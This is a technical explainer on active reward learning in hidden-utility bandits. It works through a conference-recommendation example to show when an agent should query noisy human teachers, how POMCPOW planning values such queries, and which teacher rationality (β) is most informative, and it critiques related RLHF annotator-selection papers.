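When the teacher is only slightly better than random, it takes hundreds of questions to find out which answer is correct. Halving the teacher's advantage over a coin flip roughly quadruples the number of questions needed.

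Drago and colleagues prove that a learner that only needs to rank N items may have to compare all N(N − 1)/2 pairs if it must fix its questions in advance, even with perfectly reliable teachers. If it can choose each question based on earlier answers, it can sort the items using on the order of N log N comparisons. For 100 items, that is several hundred comparisons instead of 4,950. The agent in a hidden-utility bandit can't reduce the number of comparisons this way, because the query profile chooses its pairs at random.

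### The conference example

Suppose the system can ask only the fourth professor, whose β is 0.5, and already knows the mix of papers at each conference. To rank the three paper types with 95% confidence by majority vote, it needs at most 21 answers per pair, or 63 in total. The ranking alone doesn't determine whether ICLR or ICML is the better choice, so the system must also estimate the gaps in utility between the paper types.

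ICLR's lead of 1.0 depends on two gaps: application over benchmark papers, and benchmark over theory papers. With n answers on each of these two pairs, the standard error of the estimated lead is about 3.3/√n. The system has a 95% chance of putting ICLR ahead when the true lead is about 1.645 standard errors, which requires n to be about 30. Only two in three random questions concern these pairs, so this takes about 90 questions. For Professor 2, whose β is 0.01, the same calculation gives about 43,000 answers per pair. Collecting them with one random question a day would take more than 350 years.

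These numbers depend on how close the conferences are in value. If application papers were worth 6.5 instead of 8, ICLR's lead would shrink to 0.1, and the system would need about 2,200 answers per pair from the fourth professor to avoid losing 0.1 a day.

Even 90 questions are too many for this system. With γ = 0.99, asking them all before the first recommendation would give a discounted total of at most 267, whereas recommending ICML every day without asking anyone would give 560.

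## When should the agent ask instead of act?

The conference system gives up a day of recommendations each time it asks a question, so it should ask only if the answer is likely to improve later recommendations by more than the value of that day. Suppose the system already knows each conference's mix of papers, and that benchmark papers are worth 5 and theory papers 1. Application papers are equally likely to be worth 8 or 6. ICLR is then worth 6.6 or 5.0 per recommendation, an average of 5.8, and ICML is worth 5.6 or 5.2, an average of 5.4. A system that never asks should recommend ICLR every day, for an expected discounted total of 5.8/(1 − 0.99) = 580.

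Now suppose the system can spend a day consulting an oracle that reveals what application papers are worth. It would then recommend ICLR if the answer is 8, earning 6.6 per day, or ICML if the answer is 6, earning 5.2 per day. The average is 5.9, for a total of 590. The value of information is 590 − 580 = 10. But asking delays everything by a day, which reduces the total by 1%, or 5.9. Asking first is therefore worth 0.99 × 590 = 584.1, or 4.1 more than acting at once. If the oracle took two days to answer, asking would be worth 0.9801 × 590 = 578.3, and the system would do better to recommend ICLR without asking.

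Whether the system should wait for an answer depends on how heavily it discounts later rewards, as set by the discount factor γ. If γ is below 580/590, or about 0.983, even a perfect answer is not worth a day's wait. If γ is 0.999, the system could wait 17 days for the answer and still do better than if it had not asked.

Whether to ask also depends on how sure the system already is. Let p be the probability that application papers are worth 8. Without further information, ICLR is the better choice when p is above 1/6. With γ back at 0.99, consulting the oracle for a day is worthwhile only when p is between about 5% and 69%. Outside that range, the answer is too unlikely to change the recommendation or would improve it too little. If application papers were worth either 8 or 7, asking would be useless because ICLR is better in both cases.

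If the question is worth asking, the system should ask it now. Recommending ICLR today and asking tomorrow is worth 5.8 + 0.99 × 584.1 = 584.06, slightly less than the 584.1 from asking today. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion for a bandit in which the agent can give up some reward to observe its payoff. The best strategy there is to observe for a while and then stop for good, because an agent that acts without observing its payoff faces the same decision next time, with less time left to benefit.

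This doesn't always hold in a hidden-utility bandit, because the agent usually has to learn the arms' mixes too, by pulling them. After a few days of recommendations, the system might find that ICLR and ICML offer much the same papers, so it doesn't need to ask what application papers are worth. Or it might find that the conferences differ more than expected, so a question that wasn't worth asking before becomes worthwhile.

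### When one answer is worth nothing

Teachers in a hidden-utility bandit only compare items, so they can't answer like the oracle. Suppose the system's teacher is instead the professor with β = 0.5, and every question compares an application paper with a benchmark paper. The professor prefers the benchmark paper 18% of the time if application papers are worth 8, and 38% of the time if they are worth 6. One answer in favour of the benchmark paper therefore lowers p from 50% to 33%. This is still above 1/6, so the system would keep recommending ICLR, as it would after the opposite answer, and so a single answer has zero value on its own. Three benchmark answers in a row are needed to bring p below 1/6.

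An agent that asks only when the next answer alone would justify the question will never ask this professor anything. Krueger and colleagues warn that agents following such greedy rules stop asking too early, because one more observation usually doesn't change which arm looks best.

At γ = 0.99 the greedy agent happens to be right, because two days of asking lose more value than even perfect information would add. At γ = 0.9999 it is wrong, because recommending ICLR forever is worth 58,000, while asking 30 questions and switching to ICML if the professor prefers benchmark papers at least ten times is worth about 58,400. Judged on its own, each question appears to lose about 6, but the 30 together gain about 400.

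Krueger and colleagues propose a rough remedy, the "mind-changing cost heuristic". The agent estimates how many answers it would need to change its mind and multiplies this by the cost of an answer. It asks only if the total is less than the loss it expects from never asking again, multiplied by a constant that the designer tunes. The professor's three answers cost 5.8 each, or 17.4 in total. The expected loss from never asking is 10 when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.9999, so with the constant set to 1, the agent correctly doesn't ask in the first case and asks in the second. In their simulations, the heuristic never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more robust than the others to changes in the query cost.

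Neither optimism nor Thompson sampling, two popular methods for ordinary bandits, helps the agent decide when to ask. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one possibility at random from its belief and acts as if it were true. Schulze and Evans (2018) explain in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that both methods plan for a single possible world at a time, and an agent that treats its world as known has no reason to give up reward for information.

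### Turning the bandit into a POMDP

To value a question properly, the agent has to plan with its whole belief. Freedman and colleagues make this possible by converting the bandit into a POMDP. In the conference example, the utilities 8, 5 and 1 plus the three conferences' mixes make up one hidden state s. The reward for action a, which is either an arm or a teacher, is

$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} \sum_{i} \mathcal{U}(i)\,\mathcal{D}^a(i) & \text{if } a \text{ is an arm} \\ -f^a & \text{if } a \text{ is a teacher} \end{cases}$$

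where $f^a$ is the teacher's cost. The reward for pulling an arm is its average utility rather than the utility of the item it happens to produce. This loses nothing, because the agent sees neither number and is maximising an expectation anyway. The arm's mix gives the probability of each item that the agent might observe, and the query profile and the Boltzmann formula give the probability of each answer.

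The value of a belief b, if the agent acts as well as possible from then on, satisfies

$$V(b) = \max_a \Big[ R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid b,a)\, V(b_{a,o}) \Big]$$

Here R(b,a) is the reward averaged over the belief, and $b_{a,o}$ is the belief after taking action a and observing o. For the oracle, the bracket equals 0 + 0.99 × (½ × 660 + ½ × 520) = 584.1, as before. Asking a question adds value through the second term, because the answer updates the agent's belief and so helps it choose better arms.

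The number of possible futures grows quickly with the number of steps. In the conference example, each of three arms can produce three types of paper, and each of three teachers can give either of two answers about each of three pairs. That makes 27 combinations of action and observation per step, or about 200 trillion possible sequences over ten steps.

One benefit of a hidden state that never changes is that information about it doesn't go out of date. *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a well-known problem in which an agent faces two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The agent can listen before opening a door, and what it hears is correct 85% of the time. If it hears the tiger on the left twice, it can be 97% sure the tiger is there, and it stays that sure as long as the tiger doesn't move. In the original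 version, the tiger moves to a random door each time the agent opens one, which makes everything the agent has heard useless.

The order of the answers also stops mattering. Ten answers about one pair can come in 1,024 sequences, but the agent's belief depends only on how many favoured each item, which leaves 11 cases.

Chen and colleagues prove that a problem with a constant hidden state is equivalent to a collection of fully observable problems, one for each possible state. In a hidden-utility bandit, each of these is trivial, because an agent that knew the state would pull the best arm every time. The only difficulty is that the agent doesn't know which problem it faces. Chen and colleagues' planner encourages exploration by giving each action a bonus based on how much it is likely to change the agent's belief, and it handled problems with up to 10²⁰ states. This bonus would not suit the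 conference system perfectly, because it would also reward learning things that can't affect the recommendation.

### How the planner searches

Freedman and colleagues use a general-purpose planner called POMCPOW (partially observable Monte Carlo planning with observation widening). Sunberg and Kochenderfer developed it from an earlier planner, POMCP, in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017). Silver and Veness had introduced POMCP in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010). Both planners estimate the value of each action by simulating many possible futures. They store the results in a search tree, which starts at the present and branches with every action and observation.

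One simulation in the conference example goes like this:

1. The planner draws a state at random from the current belief, for example one in which application papers are worth 6. For the moment it treats this state as true.
2. It chooses an action. For each action a it has an average result so far, Q(a), and it picks the action with the highest value of $Q(a) + c\sqrt{\ln N / N(a)}$, where N counts the visits to this point in the tree, N(a) counts how often the planner tried action a there, and c is a constant. Suppose that after 100 visits it has tried ICLR 60 times, averaging 580, and a question 10 times, averaging 575. With c = 20 the scores are 585.5 and 588.6, so it tries the question again.
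3. It simulates what the agent would see, such as the professor preferring a benchmark paper, and follows the matching branch. To stop the tree from growing too wide, it allows only about kN(a)^α different observations after an action, where k and α are constants. With k = 2 and α = 0.5, that is 4 branches after 4 tries and 20 after 100. Once it reaches the limit, it reuses an earlier observation.
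4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree. It adds that point as a new leaf, and estimates the value of everything after it with a rollout, a quick simulation that follows a simple rule.
5. It adds up the discounted rewards and updates the averages for every action along the path.

When its planning time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average. It then observes a real paper or answer, updates its belief and plans again.

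The planner can add up utilities because it sampled them in step 1. But the tree branches only on papers and answers, so the simulated agent can't base its choices on utilities that the real agent would never see.

When step 3 reuses an observation, the state in the current simulation may be unlikely to produce it. POMCPOW therefore applies Bayes' rule by sampling. It stores each state at the branch with a weight equal to the probability that the state would produce the observation, then continues the simulation from a state drawn according to these weights. At a branch where the professor preferred the benchmark paper, states in which application papers are worth 6 get a weight of 0.38, and those in which they are worth 8 get 0.18.

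Sunberg and Kochenderfer added the weights because earlier planners failed when observations were continuous, like a distance measurement. No two simulations produce exactly the same continuous observation, so each branch in those planners contained a single state. The planners therefore behaved as if the agent would know the true state after one step, and never chose an action just to gather information. In one test, a robot had to find its position by visiting a lit area before going to its target. POMCPOW scored 56 on average, while a version without weights went straight for the target and scored −7.

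The conference system needs this fix much less. A recommendation can lead to only three observations and a question to only six, so simulations keep returning to the same branches. POMCP could therefore handle the problem without widening or weights.

### Valuing the leaves

The rollout rule in step 4 can determine whether a question looks worthwhile. Freedman and colleagues compare three rules. The first takes random actions, including questions, and the second pulls random arms. The third always pulls the arm with the highest expected utility under the belief at the leaf.

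The oracle example shows why the third works best. The table gives the value of each first action if the planner uses a rollout for every later action. The calculation for the random-action rule assumes three arms and three free questions. The last row shows the mistake that Sunberg and Kochenderfer describe, where the planner assumes the agent will know the true state from the second day on.

| What the rollout does | Ask first | Recommend ICLR first |
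|---|---|---|
| Takes random actions | 234.3 | 240.1 |
| Pulls random arms | 468.6 | 474.4 |
| Pulls the best arm under the belief | 584.1 | 580.0 |
| Pulls the best arm for the true state | 584.1 | 589.9 |

With random rollouts, asking always scores 5.8 lower than recommending ICLR, because the simulated agent ignores the answer. Only the best-arm rule correctly scores asking higher. The agent could actually pull the currently best arm forever, so on average doing so earns no more than the best possible policy. It also earns no less than pulling arms at random, so its estimate is closer to the true value than the random-arm estimate is.

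Schulze and Evans found this problem in practice. They gave a tree-search planner two arms that gave a reward with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and deducted 0.5 each time it chose to observe the reward. Over 30 turns, an ideal agent would certainly observe the reward on the first few. The planner almost never did, even with 200,000 simulations per decision. Its rollouts did not use what the simulated agent had just learned, so observing seemed to have no benefit. Because the planner rarely observed rewards, it also collected little real data to improve the rollouts. Schulze and Evans got near-optimal results on most longer games by letting the rollouts learn during each simulation and by averaging several of them before extending the tree.

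The best-arm rule also has a weakness, because its simulated agent never asks another question. After one answer from the β = 0.5 professor, the best arm is still ICLR, so the rollout shows no benefit from asking. A benefit appears only when the tree is at least three answers deep. Even at γ = 0.9999, asking exactly three questions and then settling on a conference gains only about 6 on a total of 58,000. The planner would have to search much deeper to discover that 30 questions would gain 400.

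### Choosing a teacher, or only the moment to ask

Freedman and colleagues distinguish two versions of the problem. Under specific selection, asking each teacher is a separate action, so the agent decides both when to ask and whom to ask. Under general selection, the agent has a single action for asking, and a randomly chosen teacher answers. They compare general selection to standard RLHF, in which the learner doesn't choose its annotators.

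General selection shrinks the set of actions, from six to four in the conference example, which cuts the combinations of action and observation from 27 to 15 per step. Over three steps that leaves 3,375 possible sequences instead of 19,683, so the same number of simulations covers them more thoroughly. The paper describes this as a smaller state space, but the state space doesn't change, because the hidden utilities and mixes are the same in both versions.

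The drawback is that answers become less informative. The observation contains only a pair and a preference, so the agent can't tell an expert's answer from a coin flip. With the three original professors, a randomly chosen one would prefer application papers to benchmark papers 67% of the time, even though the best of them almost always does. Freedman and colleagues use specific selection by default because it did better in their simulations. They call the whole method active teacher selection, which includes converting the problem to a POMDP and solving it using POMCPOW with best-arm rollouts.

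### What is guaranteed

According to Freedman and colleagues, the action their method selects converges to the Bayes-optimal action as the number of simulations per decision grows. This is the action with the highest expected discounted utility given the agent's current belief, assuming the agent also acts optimally afterwards.

Freedman and colleagues say that the method inherits this guarantee from POMCPOW, but Sunberg and Kochenderfer wrote in their conclusion that the theoretical properties of their algorithms "remain to be proven". The papers that Freedman and colleagues cite prove the guarantee only for POMCP, a simpler planner. That proof, by Silver and Veness, assumes that the belief is correct and that the problem ends after a fixed number of steps, although Silver and Veness say that it extends to problems without an end. The claim is still plausible, because the conference example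 fits the proof fairly well. It has few possible observations, and Freedman and colleagues limit it to a finite list of states.

A guarantee of convergence in the limit is also weak. The planner in Schulze and Evans's experiment had the same kind of guarantee, yet it almost never gave up reward for information. The guarantee also doesn't depend on the rollout rule, because with enough simulations the tree covers everything that matters.

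A more useful result would bound how far the agent is from optimal after a given number of simulations. Freedman and colleagues have no such bound for their problem and rely on experiments. General bounds of this kind have only begun to appear. In *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, Kong and Indelman (2026) prove what they describe as the first probabilistic bounds, for modified versions of POMCP and POMCPOW that explore more than the originals. The error from running only n simulations shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√n, so making it ten times smaller takes at least a hundred times as many simulations. The proofs require a fixed number of steps, and Kong and Indelman leave open the case of problems that never end.

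The bounds are also too loose for decisions like the one in the oracle example, where asking the oracle improves the conference system's total by only 0.7%. In a small navigation problem where the modified POMCPOW averaged a score of about 6, the bound after 5,000 simulations was about 2, a third of the score.

Even a perfect planner can do badly if it starts with the wrong belief. If the system begins with p at 4% when application papers are actually worth 8, the Bayes-optimal policy is to recommend ICML every day and never consult the oracle. The system therefore never discovers its mistake, and it loses 100 in discounted utility.

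### Why regret is a poor yardstick

Regret combines the unavoidable losses from having to learn with the losses that better decisions would have prevented. In the oracle example, an ideal agent that pulls the best arm from the start earns 590 on average. A system that asks and then acts earns 584.1, so its regret is 5.9, even though no policy available to it could do better. If only the β = 0.5 professor is available, the best policy at γ = 0.99 is to recommend ICLR without asking, which has an expected regret of 10. If application papers then turn out to be worth 6, the regret is 20, although the system made the best choice given what it knew.

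Leaving questions out of the regret calculation would be worse, because an agent that asked forever and never pulled an arm would have zero regret.

Krueger and colleagues do use regret, and they include a penalty for each query. This measure still ranks policies correctly, since it compares them all with the same ideal total, but low regret becomes harder to achieve. In an ordinary bandit, an agent comparing two nearly equal arms loses only the small difference between them each time it tries the worse one. When it has to query to learn, it loses the full penalty each time, however close the arms are. Worst-case regret over n turns then grows in proportion to n^(2/3) instead of √n. For a million turns, n^(2/3) is 10,000 and √n is 1,000.

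Freedman and colleagues argue that the natural comparison is with the Bayes-optimal policy, which also asks questions when they are worth the turns they take. By that standard, the system that consults the oracle loses nothing and the one that acts at once loses 4.1. But the Bayes-optimal total is rarely known. For a bandit in which the agent gives up reward to see whether each pull won or lost, Krueger and colleagues estimate that computing this total takes on the order of n^(2K) steps, where n is the number of turns and K is the number of arms. With two arms and 1,000 turns, that is about a trillion steps. Schulze and Evans got around this by comparing their planner with an agent that knows the best arm from the start but still gives up reward for up to three queries.

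## Which teacher should the agent ask?

Once the agent decides that a question is worth a turn, it has to choose which teacher to ask. A teacher who sometimes makes mistakes may be the better choice, because the agent may need to know how much better one item is than another, and it can't learn that from a teacher who is always right.

Suppose the conference system needs to know whether the gap between application and benchmark papers is 3 or 1. Professor 3 almost never errs in either case, but the professor with β = 0.5 errs 18% of the time if the gap is 3 and 38% if it is 1. Over many answers, the system can infer the gap from how often this professor errs.

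A worse teacher can be more informative because how often it makes mistakes depends on the gap. The system would learn nothing by flipping some of Professor 3's answers at random. To imitate the β = 0.5 professor, it would have to flip 18% of them if the gap is 3 and 38% if the gap is 1, and it doesn't know the gap.

### How much one answer reveals about a gap

Let p be the probability that a teacher picks the better item. If the gap Δ widens slightly, p rises at the rate

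$$\frac{dp}{d\Delta} = \beta\,p(1-p)$$

For the β = 0.5 professor and a gap of 3, this is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.075. Widening the gap by 0.1 therefore makes the professor right about 0.75 percentage points more often. Such a small change is hard to see because individual answers vary by chance, with a variance of p(1 − p). Fisher information, a standard measure of how much data reveal about an unknown number, is the square of the rate divided by the variance:

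$$I = \frac{[\beta\,p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = \beta^2\,p(1-p)$$

After n answers, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(nI), so the agent needs about 1/I answers to reduce the standard error to 1. The table shows 1/I for several teachers when the true gap is 3.

| β | How often the teacher is right | Answers needed for a standard error of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.75% | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 409 |
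| 0.5 | 82% | 27 |
| 0.8 | 92% | 21 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 101 |
| 5 | 99.99997% | 131,000 |
| 50 | Practically always | More than 10⁶¹ |

A higher β makes p more sensitive to the gap, which raises the factor β². It also makes mistakes rarer, which shrinks p(1 − p). To find the best compromise for a given gap, set the derivative of I with respect to β to zero. This gives

$$\beta\Delta\,(2p-1) = 2$$

and the solution is βΔ ≈ 2.4. At that point the teacher is right 92% of the time, or wrong about once in twelve answers. The ideal β is therefore about 0.8 for a gap of 3, but 2.4 for a gap of 1.

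This result applies to choosing a teacher for a given pair. When the agent instead chooses a pair for a given teacher, β is fixed and the information is highest when p is one half, which is why Drago and colleagues found that the most similar items were the most useful to compare. An even split is a bad sign in a teacher, however, because a teacher who answers at random also produces one.

Even with the ideal teacher, the agent needs about 230 answers to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the gap, because I peaks at about 0.44/Δ².

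### The professors and the tests

Freedman and colleagues say that in the conference example, asking the noisy Professor 2 will sometimes be more informative than asking the more rational Professor 3. This is correct if information means Fisher information, because Professor 3 reveals more only about gaps smaller than about 0.37, and the gaps between paper types are 3, 4 and 7.

Professor 2, whose β is 0.01, is a poor example of a useful noisy teacher. The system would need about 108,000 of this professor's answers to tell a gap of 3 from a gap of 1 with 95% confidence. After a thousand answers, the standard error of the estimated gap would still be 6.3, and the utilities span a range of only 7. Professor 2 is almost as useless for finding the order, which would take about 12,000 answers with 95% confidence, whereas Professor 3 reveals it in one answer. The example needs a fourth professor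 with a β near 0.8.

The three COVID-19 tests in the vaccine example show this better. The symptoms have utilities of 8, 3 and 0.5, so the gaps between them are 2.5, 5 and 7.5. The table gives the number of answers needed for a standard error of 1, using the published β values.

| Gap | Survey (β = 0.36) | Antigen (β = 1.32) | PCR (β = 2.54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 38 | 17 | 89 |
| 5 | 63 | 423 | 51,000 |
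| 7.5 | 131 | 11,400 | 29 million |

The antigen test reveals most about the gap of 2.5, and the survey reveals most about the other two. The smallest numbers are optimistic because the formula assumes enough answers for some mistakes to turn up, and 17 antigen results on the smallest gap would contain fewer than one mistake on average. The fees of 0.006, 0.21 and 0.31 hardly affect the choice, because any test also uses up a turn on which the agent could have earned at least 5.

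However, these β values are probably too high because of the missing division described earlier. With the corrected values of about 0.05, 0.18 and 0.34, the PCR test is the most informative about all three gaps. The advantage of the less reliable tests would then come entirely from that missing division.

### When the order is enough

The agent doesn't always need to know how much better one outcome is than another. In the fruit example, each arm gives only one kind of fruit, so it's enough to know that apples are better than bananas. A ranking can also be enough when arms give mixtures, as in the choice between ICML and AAAI. In the vaccine example, the best vaccine leaves the most patients without symptoms and none with a fever, so the ranking of symptoms is enough to identify it.

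In these cases the most reliable teacher is best, if all teachers cost the same. Suppose the agent knows the size of a gap but not its direction. If one teacher is right 90% of the time and another 70%, the agent can imitate the second by reversing a random quarter of the first one's answers, since 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. The second teacher therefore can't tell the agent anything the first can't.

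By Bayes' rule, each answer multiplies the odds in favour of the item the teacher chose by e^(βΔ). The log odds therefore move by βΔ in the right direction with probability p and in the wrong direction with probability 1 − p, for an average gain of βΔ(2p − 1). This gain keeps growing as the teacher improves, while the information about the size of Δ falls once p passes 92%.

| How often the teacher is right | Information about the size of the gap, times Δ² | Average evidence about the order |
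|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 80% | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| 92% | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 0.21 | 4.5 |

Compared with a teacher who is right 80% of the time, one who is right 99% of the time reveals less about how much better one option is than another, but gives more than five times as much evidence about which is better.

### Choosing one answer at a time

An agent that starts out knowing neither the order nor the size may want to ask different teachers at different times. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* proposes a greedy rule for choosing among them. The learner receives a random pair of items. For each teacher, it works out the two beliefs it could hold after the answer and, given its current belief, how far each would be from the truth on average. It then asks the teacher with the lowest expected error. The researchers tried two measures of error: the squared distance between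 the believed and true values, and log loss, which is low when the belief gives the truth a high probability.

The paper rejects another common criterion, which favours the answer that rules out the most possibilities. A higher β always scores better on that criterion, even when it doesn't make the agent's belief more accurate.

The test case was a restaurant recommender. Each restaurant had scores from 1 to 10 for cleanliness and spiciness, and was either vegan-friendly or not. Its value was a weighted sum of these three features, with unknown weights between −10 and 10. For each question, the learner could choose from 21 simulated teachers, with β values evenly spaced from 0 to 4. The researchers ran this 100 times, with new weights and 100 questions each time. They compared the greedy rule with always asking the most rational teacher, asking a random one, and always asking the teacher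 with β = 1.

Both versions of the greedy rule beat all three alternatives, and each did best on the error measure it was designed to reduce. The learner began with the most rational teachers and moved to less rational ones as it became more certain. When its belief is spread evenly around a gap of zero, the learner mainly needs to find out which item is better. Once it is fairly sure of that, it learns more from a teacher's mistakes. For some of these narrower beliefs, a teacher with a β of about 1 was the most informative.

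The simulation probably overstates how useful this is for recommending restaurants. If a perfect teacher prefers a restaurant that is 3 points cleaner but 2 points less spicy, and otherwise the same, then 3 times the cleanliness weight must exceed 2 times the spiciness weight. Enough such answers, about pairs that trade off the features in different ways, determine the ratios of all the weights. Only the overall scale remains unknown, and the recommender doesn't need it, because doubling every weight changes no recommendation. The researchers measured errors in the weights themselves, so some of the greedy rule's advantage may come from learning that scale.

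The range of teachers was also unusual. Two random restaurants typically differed in value by about 30, so the ideal β for estimating that gap is about 0.08. The least rational teacher who was better than random had a β of 0.2, and would make a mistake on such a pair only once in 400 answers. Nearly all the mistakes therefore came from pairs that were close in value.

### Learning the gap and making the decision

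Freedman and colleagues describe the greedy rule as a one-step approximation to their own planning method. The rule does look only one answer ahead, but it is also designed to make the belief accurate, whereas the agent in a hidden-utility bandit uses the belief only to choose better arms.

The example from the previous section shows the difference. The gap between application and benchmark papers is equally likely to be 3 or 1, and the system recommends ICLR unless it becomes fairly sure that the gap is 1. The table shows what a single comparison of an application paper with a benchmark paper would achieve. The last column is the expected gain from all later recommendations at γ = 0.99, before subtracting the loss from the day spent asking.

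| β | Expected squared error in the gap afterwards (1 before asking) | Gain in later recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 0.92 | 1.27 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0 |

A rule that minimises squared error would choose the teacher with β = 1.2, but a single answer from the one with β = 1.5 is worth more. The β = 1.5 teacher rarely chooses the benchmark paper, so when it does, the choice is stronger evidence that the gap is 1. A day's recommendation is worth 5.8, more than either answer, so the system should not ask. If γ were 0.999, the β = 1.5 teacher's answer would be worth 12.7 and the system should ask for it. The greedy rule would ask in both cases, because it keeps asking until its belief is certain enough.

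On the other hand, measuring accuracy keeps the agent from making the mistake of never asking when no single answer would change its decision. A rule based on squared error would keep asking, since every answer reduces the expected error a little. A planner that looked far enough ahead could avoid both mistakes.

Planning also lets the agent weigh errors by their consequences. An error in the gap between application and benchmark papers shifts ICLR's estimated lead over ICML three times as much as an equal error in the gap between benchmark and theory papers, but a rule that adds up squared errors counts the two equally.

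### Teachers with specialisms

So far, each teacher has had the same β for every subject. Daniels-Koch and Freedman dropped this assumption when they defined the expertise problem, in which the reliability of a teacher's answer depends on how well that teacher knows the relevant part of the task. They built the problem into an existing benchmark for RLHF, used it to evaluate a leading algorithm, and released the code so that others could test solutions.

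An agent that knows which teacher is good at what can ask far fewer questions. Suppose a doctor has a β of 2 on medical questions and 0.1 on legal ones, and a lawyer has the reverse. If the two options in each comparison differ in utility by 1, the specialist is right 88% of the time and the other teacher 52%. An agent that always asks the specialist and takes the majority of three answers is right 96% of the time. An agent that picks a teacher at random and doesn't record who answered gets right answers 70% of the time, and needs a majority vote over 15 answers to reach 95%.

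Daniels-Koch and Freedman's method was to ask the most rational teacher. This works for the doctor and the lawyer, whether the system needs the order or the size, because even the specialists are right less than 92% of the time. It would be the wrong choice for measuring a gap that the specialist never gets wrong. Freedman and colleagues also object that this method doesn't weigh how informative an answer will be against its cost.

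Teachers' specialisms are harder to represent in the conference example than in chatbot training. Comparing a theory paper with a benchmark paper involves two subjects, so a professor who knows only one of them doesn't have an obvious β for the pair. In chatbot training, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, so the developers can give each annotator a separate β for each kind of prompt.

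### Choosing annotators for language models

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses such a table of β values to choose both the next comparison and the annotator. It assumes that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of numerical features, which come from a language model with its last layer removed. The learner estimates the weights.

With many weights, the information is a matrix instead of a single number. The determinant of this matrix measures how precisely the data pin down all the weights together. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights, and a D-optimal design is a set of questions that makes the determinant as large as possible. The ideal design depends on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know, so the method works in steps:

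1. It estimates the weights from the answers so far.
2. For every available comparison and annotator, it uses this estimate to calculate how much an answer would increase the determinant.
3. It chooses the comparison and annotator with the largest increase, asks for the answer, and updates the estimate.

If z is the difference between the features of the two answers and H is the information matrix so far, step 3 amounts to choosing the highest value of

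$$\beta^2\,p(1-p)\; z^{\top} H^{-1} z$$

The first part is the information about a single gap, as before. The second part is large when the comparison involves combinations of features that earlier questions covered poorly. Because the second part doesn't depend on the annotator, the method selects the annotator with the highest β²p(1 − p) for any comparison. When the estimated gap is near zero, that is the annotator with the highest β.

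The researchers prove that the most rational annotator isn't always the most informative, and conclude that developers shouldn't ask only lawyers and judges about legal questions. The theorem is correct, but this advice follows only if the lawyers are right more than about 92% of the time on the comparisons in question. The 63% to 77% agreement rates between annotators and researchers mentioned earlier imply accuracy of about 76% to 87% if everyone is equally reliable. At that level, a more reliable annotator gives more information about both the order and the size. A less reliable annotator could still be more informative on the comparisons that are much easier than average.

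In a simulated test of the method, choosing comparisons actively reduced error more than choosing teachers actively. The simulation had 20 teachers, five kinds of question and 10,000 possible comparisons, of which the learner could use 1,000. Each teacher's β for each kind of question was a random number between 0 and 2. The average error in the weights was 3.30 when the learner chose both comparisons and teachers at random, 2.16 when it chose only the teachers actively, 1.48 when it chose only the comparisons actively, and 1.25 when it chose both actively.

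These errors are large, though. The true weights are all 0.5 or −0.5, so estimating all five as zero would give an error of about 1.12, which is lower than the best method's.

The simulation also hardly tests the claim about less rational teachers. The two options in a comparison differ in reward by only about 0.27 on average, so even a teacher with a β of 2 is right only about 63% of the time. As a result, the most informative teacher was nearly always the most rational one. This also explains why the method did better when the researchers raised the upper limit of β from 1 to 2 and then to 3. They attribute the improvement to a wider range of teachers, but raising the limit also made the best teachers more reliable.

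A second experiment used real preferences from PRISM, a dataset that records which annotator made each judgement. The researchers had 42,306 comparisons, and sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. They estimated a β for each group on each topic, then let each method choose 5,000 comparisons for training a reward model. The features came from Gemma-7b-it, a small language model from Google.

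The researchers tested whether better estimates led to better choices by using each reward model to pick the best of two to four answers to a question, then checking the score people had given that answer. The table gives the average scores when the learner selected comparisons in batches of 50 or 100.

| What the learner chose actively | Average human score, batches of 50 | Average human score, batches of 100 |
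|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and annotators | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparisons only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both annotators and comparisons worked best, but it beat random selection by only 0.5 to 1.0 points. Choosing annotators alone helped in one case and slightly hurt in the other, while choosing comparisons alone did worse than random selection in both. The gains were larger on a separate test. On an easy set of chatbot comparisons, the reward model picked the right answer 91% of the time when the learner had chosen both, compared with 79% under random selection. On code comparisons, the same reward model was right only 56% to 63% of the time.

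The method also needs the β values before it can choose a teacher. There are 308, one for each of the 14 groups on each of the 22 topics, and estimating them requires separate preference data. To fix the scale, the researchers set β to 1 for every group on the first topic. This assumes that all 14 groups are equally reliable on that topic, which was unnecessary because setting β for one group would have fixed the scale.

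### People or models as annotators

Developers can also ask a language model to compare answers. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a conceptual framework that includes this option. Active learning, in which a system chooses which data people label, usually assumes that every item has one correct label, that annotators never make mistakes, and that all labels cost the same. Gruber and colleagues drop these assumptions and add a separate step for choosing the annotator. They note that earlier methods for combining cheap annotators with experts treated all disagreement as noise, and argue that some of it reflects reasonable differences. Choosing annotators by β has the same weakness, since it counts every departure from the shared utility function as a mistake.

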